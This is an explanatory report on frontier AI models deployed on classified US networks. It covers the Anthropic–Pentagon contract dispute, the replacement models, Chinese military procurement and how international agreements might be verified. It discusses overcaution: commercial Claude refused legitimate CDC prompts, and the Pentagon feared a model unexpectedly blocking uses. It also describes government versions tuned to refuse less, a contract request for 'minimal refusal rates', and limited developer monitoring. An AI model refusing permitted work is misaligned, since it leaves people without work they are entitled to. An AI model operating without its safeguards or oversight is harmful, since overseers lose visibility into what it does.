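# Classified government use of frontier AI models and the transparency that mutual restraint requires

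## What is a classified AI deployment, and what would rivals agree to limit?

A classified AI deployment is an AI model running on a government network that handles secret or more sensitive information. Governments have kept computers on such networks for decades. The newer development is that the models come from the same companies whose chatbots the public uses. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 2026, listed eight technology companies that had agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Four months earlier, in its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) had set the goal of putting leading AI models in the hands of its three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The older name survives in the technical guides.)

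Over roughly the same period, several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI development, with rivals such as the United States and China in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why these proposals repeatedly face the problem of verification. A state that restrains itself alone may give its rival a strategic advantage, so it may refuse to do so unless it can trust that the rival is doing the same. That trust is especially hard to establish when the chips are on a secret military network.

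### Models, training and compute

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. Chips run the model over enormous quantities of text and other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions slightly. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of linked, specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a finished model using a smaller, chosen set of data. For instance, an intelligence agency might fine-tune a commercial model on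 its own past reports. Inference is running the model to get answers, such as when someone types a question into a chatbot, and it doesn't change the weights.

A limit could easily cover one of these activities and miss the others. More computing power in the initial training still improves capability, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply afterward. Some refine the model for particular tasks, and others let it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. So a state that had promised not to train a larger model could still make its existing one more capable.

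Compute is the processing that AI chips do, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a chip by its speed in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and a developer can reach a given total by running many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement can limit either the total or the speed. The total measures what somebody did, while the speed measures what a facility could do. An inspector who can count the chips in a building and knows how long they have been running can calculate the maximum possible total without seeing any of the work.

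### Classified networks and impact levels

The United States sorts sensitive information into three main levels, according to DW: confidential, secret and top secret. The higher the level, the more harm the government expects from disclosure. Secret material cannot be stored on an ordinary office computer or commercial cloud, so the Pentagon runs separate networks, with NIPRNet for unclassified work and SIPRNet for secret work.

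Cloud computing complicates this because a company owns the computers and often uses them to serve many customers at once. The Pentagon addresses this with a set of grades called impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, defines them, and the definitions below follow its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

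| Level | Data it may hold | Who shares the cloud, and how they reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Any customer, over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | Mainly government bodies and their contractors; most defence users connect through NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal or defence users and their contractors; most defence users connect through NIPRNet |
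| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | Federal or defence users and their contractors, over SIPRNet or other approved private circuits |

The step from IL5 to IL6 matters most for secrecy between states. Data at IL5 are sensitive but unclassified. Despite its military branding, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI site, began as an unclassified deployment at this level. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) describes its launch in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini that the department had approved for IL5.

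At IL6, the cloud provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to classified work and keep it separate from everything else it runs. Only providers under contract to the Pentagon or another federal body may offer such a service, so DISA does not count it as commercially available. Yet DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product. An outsider who knows the public product can therefore guess a good deal about the classified infrastructure, but very little about what it is used for.

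A classified cloud does not need its own building either. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion volume for officials who run programs in the cloud, counts part of a commercial building as "on-premises" if defence personnel directly control that part. Secret and ordinary computing can therefore share a building in principle, which would make them harder to tell apart from outside.

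The May 2026 press release refers to "Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks but does not define the term. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says IL7 supports "highly restricted data", while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. "Semi-official" seems right, because DISA's January 2025 guide covers only IL2 to IL6 and leaves missions above secret to other policies. An older edition, from the Department of Defense, refers readers who need a cloud above secret to the intelligence agencies, which have their own approved services.

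A notice posted under DISA's name on a contracts website, *Top Secret (TS) Network Deployment and Security Accreditation Integration*, describes work on a top secret network "at Impact Level 7 (IL-7)". This is weak evidence, since the notice is a reposted listing and no substitute for a definition, but it fits the Pentagon's public use of the label. The sensible reading is that IL7 means networks above secret, in practice top secret. Officials seem to use the term without a published official definition, so it is a poor basis for a treaty clause.

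### The standoff that makes the question pressing

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will act to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate them. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals could begin with spying and escalate to covert tampering with a training run, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. They argue that each side has reason to hold back because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is very hard. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position and that it doesn't depend on a treaty.

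The same paper treats transparency about data centres as one way to keep the standoff from turning into a war. A state that cannot tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one serving ordinary consumers may attack the wrong one, or attack everything. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections from each other, so they need not rely on spying alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems might one day inspect sites and report only whether a facility was creating new destabilising models, without classified material leaving the building.

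None of this forbids military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI-enabled weapons, and the careful use of AI in command and control, as increasingly essential to military strength. They want states to deter any project that would give one country an advantage no other country could counter. On a natural reading, a secret network on which analysts summarise reports would not count. But rivals would have to judge whether a project is "destabilising", which is difficult when the facility is designed to keep them out.

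Other proposals try to replace the judgement with a number. A scaling threshold is a ceiling that a state agrees not to exceed, either on the compute used to train a model or on the capabilities it shows in tests. Baker and colleagues give an example of each: a model trained with fewer than X operations, or one that scores below Y on an evaluation of a specific risk. Koopmanschap and Barten instead use "compute threshold" to mean the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. A cluster above that threshold has enough chips to need watching, but a state could own one well above it and still keep the agreement by running only permitted work.

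Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary version of such limits, in which work halts once models show hazardous abilities such as hacking. They point out that militaries want those abilities, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. This is a fair objection to a promise that the other side can't check. Whether it also applies to one that can be checked depends on how reliable the checks are.

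### Existence, use and compliance

Baker and colleagues define verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Between states, they require the check to work even against a government determined to hide its cheating. The inspected state provides evidence, and the checking state tests it. In an agreement between two rivals, each would be both, since each has chips to account for and a reason to doubt the other.

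Technical papers call these parties the prover and the verifier, and the prover is usually the operator of a particular cluster. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle time, while the verifier gets a reading from a power meter it trusts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the prover must show that no undeclared workloads ran on its cluster. A company may operate a classified cluster that holds a government's secrets, so the inspected state has to answer for both the company and the government.

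Determining whether a rival is complying involves three questions that need quite different evidence: whether a facility exists, what its operators run on it, and whether that work breaks a rule. Suppose two states have agreed to a ceiling on training compute, and a satellite photographs a large new data centre on one side's army base. The photograph shows that the facility exists, but not whether its operators are using the chips to answer analysts' questions, simulate weather or train a model. If the inspected state then shows that it is training a model, the other state still cannot judge compliance until it knows how many operations the run took and whether it continued an earlier run somewhere else.

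Baker and colleagues divide the work similarly. They say a verification scheme has to establish that nobody has hidden data centres, that the inspected party can account for the use of the known ones, that its models and their outputs were produced as it claims, and that what it has declared meets the rules. On the last point, they caution that even with proof that a model stayed under X operations, somebody still has to show that X was the right limit.

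Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention goes to checking that known, monitored facilities comply, with less given to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They are fairly confident about the monitored facilities, partly because inspectors who remained in doubt could insist on cutting power to the whole site. But they assess only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. That may be reasonable for a commercial data centre, but for a cluster that supports military operations it omits the main obstacle, since few governments would let a rival's inspectors decide whether their intelligence systems stay on.

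Verifying limits on a classified AI system requires information that classification is meant to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a conflict between providing enough evidence to show compliance and keeping commercial and national security interests confidential. On an ordinary cluster, confidentiality mostly means protecting a company's models, data and code from theft, but on a classified one even the timing of activity could be sensitive, because a sudden burst at an intelligence agency's data centre may reveal to a rival that an operation is under way. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. That presumption works when an innocent state has little reason to refuse. However, a government guarding its war plans and a government hiding a forbidden training run would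 both turn inspectors away, and a rival could not tell them apart from outside.

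## Which frontier models run on classified networks?

Until early 2026, the Pentagon's classified systems relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. By September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had taken over at least part of Claude's work, and in October news outlets reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether. An unusual amount of this history is public because Anthropic sued the government and both sides had to put facts on record. The court record is more specific than any of the press releases.

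### Claude's head start

The best single source is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced the models publicly on 6 June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed them, but it named no agency and gave no impact level.

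One of those partners was Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Its Maven Smart System helps the military sort and analyse intelligence, and Claude ran inside it on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that, of GenAI.mil's original partners, only Anthropic also had models in the department's classified work.

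*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The money was for "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of only answering a question. The Pentagon did not specify the missions. Since $200 million is a ceiling, the awards don't show how much the department spent, and they don't show that all four companies had models on secret networks. The contracts were also hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had to sue for, and it appeared almost fourteen months after the awards.

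Some official approvals connected to Claude also do not show that it runs on classified networks. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, authorised Claude for IL4 and IL5, which are both unclassified grades. Anthropic separately holds a top secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's security agency granted after 18 months of vetting. That clearance lets the company support classified projects but does not approve any particular model. The name "Claude Gov" does not reliably indicate classified use either, because in August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration agreed to offer it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

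The court's order also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories. After President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic, the agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, and it sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Some of its projects therefore probably relied on Claude, but the instruction doesn't show whether any of them were classified.

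### The dispute over two contract limits

The dispute that ended Claude's position on classified networks began over an unclassified system, GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025, while discussing adding Claude to that system, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

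Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon objected on grounds of both practicality and authority. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that both categories had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), the department refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

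Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations, but the court treated it as an offer to relax the rules. A commander would have good reason to dislike making that call during a battle. But the limits were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

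On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk", meaning a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

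The government used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, which is why two courts have reached opposite results on similar facts. On 27 August, the judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge also noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk.

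On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The outcome matters a great deal to Anthropic but has less effect on which models the Pentagon runs, because even the California judge's preliminary order in March left the department free to switch suppliers.

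Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April 2026 and gave government partners access to it. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun deploying it. Breaking Defense carried the same report and noted that the model was not yet publicly available. These reports are weaker evidence than the undisputed facts about Claude, and they don't establish which network the NSA used. If they are right, an intelligence agency was running a more advanced model than outsiders could buy, during a government-wide ban on its maker.

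### The replacements and the May 2026 agreements

xAI had recently signed an agreement allowing Grok in classified settings, according to Executive Gov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, although sources doubted that it could be an equivalent replacement for Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then, under pressure from inside and outside the company, added surveillance safeguards of the kind Anthropic had wanted. When the ban came, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were available only on the military's unclassified systems, so OpenAI's February announcement was a promise of future access.

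The agreements of 1 May 2026 increased the number of companies supplying AI for classified networks. The Pentagon first named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined a few hours later. All eight agreed to provide AI for IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use", the standard that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon's stated aims were to combine data more easily and to help personnel understand the situation in the field and make decisions. It also wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier.

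Not all eight companies supply frontier models. Michael told CNBC that the department had wanted a mix of companies with proprietary models, open-source providers, and infrastructure firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Google belong in the first group. SpaceX presumably signed to supply Grok, since it had acquired xAI in February. Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up it backs, seem the most likely open-source suppliers. With an open model, the Pentagon could hold the weights itself and adjust them without going back to the developer.

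The Pentagon's announcement left out most of what a rival would want to know. It did not say when any model would become available or what, if anything, the department was paying. News reports listed the companies without identifying the model versions they would supply. Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as now approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some firms were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop asked which companies had full authorisation and got no reply. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. The May list is best read as naming companies with permission to proceed.

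The work may be fairly dull. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington, told DefenseScoop that the department is "a world of paper" and that the models could take over much of its form-filling and formatting. The same model can also analyse intelligence for a military operation, so a rival can't tell from the name on a contract which kind of work is going on.

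### How far the Pentagon has moved off Claude

The move was uneven. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But Federal News Network reported in May that many people across the government considered Anthropic's tools better than the competition's, and that military users had been slow to give them up.

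Michael gave the clearest statement of progress on 10 September, when he told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The work that ran through Maven and Palantir had moved months earlier, and he expected to finish the transition by the end of September. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. These remarks are the best public evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were in use, not just under contract, on a system that had run Claude on classified networks.

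The 90% figure is harder to interpret. It could be a share of software systems, users or questions asked, and these shares could be very different. If the last tenth contained the programs that were hardest to move, it might also have included some of the most important ones. Michael had also run the failed negotiations, so he had an interest in presenting the change as painless. The figure is good evidence that most of the move had happened, but it doesn't show how much computing the classified systems use.

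The Pentagon had probably finished removing Claude by early October. The Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC story of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026), a Spanish report from two weeks later, also reports the Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Both may well rest on the same BBC story, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The Korean report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, while the Spanish headline calls it unexplained. The Korean report's explanation is plausible, given how deeply contractors had built Claude into their products.

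The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one model, with a presidential order behind the effort. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael recalling a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can move to whichever model is ahead, so its classified systems should now follow the commercial frontier more closely than when Claude was the only choice. What the companies train for everyone therefore largely determines what the military can run on classified networks, at least while the Pentagon buys its models instead of building them.

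### GenAI.mil is a separate system

News coverage often conflates the classified deployments with GenAI.mil, partly because the same brands appear on both. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the site, which until then had offered only Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three are approved there only up to IL5, which does not cover classified data. The ChatGPT version, ChatGPT Mil, is for paperwork-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

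The usage figures are for this unclassified site. In its May announcement, the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of "agents" in five months. These figures may make the system sound more powerful than it is. At a conference in September, one official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon and the official may mean different things by "agent". A saved set of instructions for filling in travel forms is much easier to build than software that works through a long task by itself.

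The table below keeps the two kinds of deployment apart for the four best-known models.

| Model | Pentagon's classified systems | GenAI.mil (unclassified, IL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | In use by 2025; reportedly gone by early October 2026 | Planned, then dropped because of the dispute |
| ChatGPT | Agreement in February 2026; in use on Maven by September | Since 31 August 2026 |
| Grok | Agreement by late February 2026; in use on Maven by September | Since 31 August 2026 |
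| Gemini | Agreement in May 2026; under test in June | Since December 2025 |

Gemini's row is the least certain. Google has had an agreement for classified networks since May, but in his September remarks about Maven, Michael praised only ChatGPT and Grok. The distinction between the two columns may also become less clear. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department planned to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7. If that happens, outsiders will no longer be able to tell from the site's name whether the work is classified.

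### What Chinese procurement notices show

The evidence on China comes from notices in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, invite companies to supply equipment and software. Researchers at CSET have analysed thousands of AI-related notices from the past three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. As in the United States, the country's most capable models seem to come from commercial laboratories, and the military adopts them afterwards.

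In a March 2025 notice, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and could carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025 another unit sought a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other notices sought DeepSeek models for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". This is a wider range of uses than the Pentagon has publicly described for its own classified models, but the difference probably reflects how the two militaries publish information more than what they do.

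PLA units have also asked for American chips. Despite American export controls, a research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025 for modelling work with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. In July 2025 a notice called for a server with Nvidia H20s. A year earlier, a unit had tried to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

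A laboratory could not train a frontier model on sixteen H100s. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit formats common in AI training, so sixteen running at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10^23. They would take about 200 years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. The two models are also modest in size, with 70 billion and 32 billion weights. A laboratory could certainly run them on this equipment, and probably fine-tune them.

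A notice is good evidence that a military unit wanted something and had a use in mind, but much weaker evidence of a working system. After publishing it, the unit still has to choose a supplier, receive the goods and get the software to work as specified, and a purchase can fail at any of these points. This is especially true of controlled chips, since a request for an H100 doesn't prove that anybody delivered one. McFaul and Bresnick write that they can't judge the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from the documents, or make comprehensive claims about its adoption of military AI.

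Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the notices do require domestic technology, consistent with his argument, but the requests for Nvidia hardware show that at least some units were willing to take the risk. Huang has an interest in selling the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for tighter restrictions. But the notices are the military's own documents, and they are enough to establish that PLA units have sought American chips.

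The evidence of actual use is stronger for American models than for Chinese ones. The May 2026 agreements, much like procurement notices, record an intention to use certain suppliers on certain networks. But a court order also contains undisputed facts about Claude, and an official has described what users think of ChatGPT and Grok. China's public notices have no such follow-up, so it is reasonable to believe that the PLA uses commercial models for some military work, but not to be confident about any particular system.

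The notices could also leave out many projects. A military is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive work, and some Chinese models can be used without a purchase. DeepSeek releases weights that anyone can download, so a unit that already has suitable chips could copy a model onto a closed network without publishing a notice or signing a contract with the developer.

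## How do government-only versions differ, and who can see inside them?

The simplest way to set up a model for secret use is to copy its weights onto a closed network, which need not change the model. A government can also connect the model to classified documents, fine-tune it, or have the developer make it refuse fewer requests. Outsiders know a fair amount about the refusals because two lawsuits made documents about them public, but they know much less about the fine-tuning.

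### Moving the weights

A public chatbot normally runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, so the developer can log conversations, block answers or replace the model. On a classified network, the developer may lose all of these powers. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes an April court filing in which the company said that once the Pentagon deploys Claude, Anthropic has no visibility into it, no technical control over it and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a strong incentive to say this while it was fighting the supply chain risk label, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the company's lack of access as undisputed.

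Nobody has published the details of how new versions reach the network. Presumably the copy stays the same until someone installs a newer version. Anthropic says the Pentagon can test each model before deploying it.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the company's models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, meaning computers carried on equipment such as a drone. OpenAI also runs its own "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers as acceptable or unacceptable. It says it can update these classifiers. To do that on a classified network, OpenAI's staff or software must have some way in, but the company doesn't explain how an update gets onto the network or what information comes back out.

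Google's arrangement is less clear. A spokesperson told Reuters that Google was providing access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. This suggests Google or its cloud business hosts the model and the Pentagon sends it requests, but it doesn't establish who holds the weights.

### Reading classified documents and learning from them

A model can use secret information without further training if software finds the relevant documents and adds their text to the question. The Decoder reports that this was the only arrangement the Pentagon had allowed up to early 2026, so models could read classified data but not be trained on it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays a report by MIT Technology Review that models such as Claude answered questions in classified settings, including for the analysis of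 targets in Iran. The reports don't identify which archives the models can search, though access to those archives could matter more to an analyst than a slightly better model.

The same MIT Technology Review report, citing a defence official, said the Pentagon was discussing plans to go further and let companies train military versions on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects, on copies of the companies' models. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Decoder adds that the department wanted to first test how well models did with unclassified data.

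Secret information is harder to restrict once a model has been trained on it. When a model only reads documents to answer a question, ordinary access controls can limit which ones it uses for each user. Training leaves traces of the documents in the weights, which are shared by all users. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one such model, it could reveal information to staff without the clearance to see it. An agency could keep a separate model for each group of cleared users, but a rival would then have to wonder about several secret versions instead of one.

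These accounts all rest on one article and one official. The public evidence supports the claim that the Pentagon planned to have developers' models trained on classified data, but none of the accounts reports that the training has begun.

Military knowledge can still shape a model indirectly. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers called for "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Biddle found in the released documents that the companies could receive briefings on missions and threats, and benchmark datasets for military uses. A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers. A developer can use a good one to see where its model fails, then gather other data to fix the weakness without training on the military's files.

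Claude Gov may be an example of that. Anthropic describes it as a custom set of models, built on feedback from government customers, that better understand intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to national security. Anthropic does not say how it made the models or which public model it started from, and it gives no scores. The most likely method is fine-tuning, since better command of a dialect is hard to get from instructions or filters alone. If The Decoder is right that models had not yet learned from classified data, Anthropic must have used other material.

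"Tailored" can also mean very little. Vincent reported that the Pentagon used the word for ChatGPT Mil, the unclassified version on GenAI.mil, but the features it listed were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, all found in the ordinary product, with more to follow. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI has said it intends to offer the government "custom models for national security". That is a clearer promise of a different model, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

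### Refusing less

Developers restrict a model in several ways, and a government version can differ in each. The California court described three layers of protection on the commercial Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt and can't block anything or change the model's behaviour. The court also contrasted the commercial usage policy with a looser one that, by January 2026, allowed the Pentagon's platform partners to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection.

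The model itself also behaves differently. Anthropic says that Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Ordinary refusals can block legitimate government work. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A public health agency may need to ask about dangerous diseases in ways that would look alarming from an anonymous member of the public, and an intelligence analyst has the same problem with almost any secret file.

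Anthropic also says that Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but its announcement doesn't include the results. If one model refuses less than another, the two should score differently on at least some refusal tests, so a reader can't assume that a public Claude model's published safety scores also apply to Claude Gov.

The Pentagon has asked OpenAI for something similar. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, which The Intercept obtained through its records lawsuit, that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft from the department and that the company had rejected the wording. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract does not contain it.

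There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation hours later, after the publication had contacted OpenAI. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 shows that OpenAI agreed that day to some expanded version of the document with the same number, "P00003". This doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the clause, because the signed version could have had different wording. It seems safe to conclude that the Pentagon asked for the clause, since OpenAI's own explanation depends on that.

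The clause is also vague. The readable part sets no percentage and lists no subjects, so "minimal" could mean anything from removing only needless refusals to removing nearly all of them. The signature came three weeks before OpenAI announced its classified agreement, so the clause may not have been written with a classified network in mind.

Google reportedly went further than OpenAI. The Information reported that Google's April 2026 agreement requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, described the same term in a public post. This gives the report some support, although the post doesn't make clear whether Turner had seen the contract. Turner, quoted in Fortune (2026), described spending two months trying to prevent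 the deal.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That commitment is meaningful, but it would still allow OpenAI to supply a safety-trained model that answers many questions the public version declines.

### Whether the government gets better models

Anthropic's Mythos model, which reportedly reached the National Security Agency before its public release, is the best evidence that the government has had earlier access than the public. Axios reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration was moving to deploy Mythos across the federal government, while agency heads were trying to work out how to protect their systems from attacks that used it. The government's advantage was early access. The reports do not describe a stronger model that Anthropic built for the government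 and withheld from everyone else.

In other cases the government has been behind. The official who told Vincent about getting more done with Claude at home blamed GenAI.mil for lacking API access and not working inside an email inbox. These are limits of the software around the model, and they would make even the newest model less useful. A frontier model's name on a government system is therefore poor evidence of what people there can do with it. GenAI.mil is unclassified, though, so the complaint doesn't show that classified systems have the same limits.

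The Pentagon may have a more lasting advantage in what it knows about upcoming models. Under the 2025 contracts, the four companies agreed to brief it on the performance of frontier models and likely future trends, and to hold exercises on the risks of upcoming models so that it could "avoid strategic surprise". So even when the Pentagon uses the same model as the public, it may know more about the next one than a foreign government does.

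### The developer and its cleared staff

Anthropic is the best-documented case, and it can see very little. It cannot even read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. Biddle recounts that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war.

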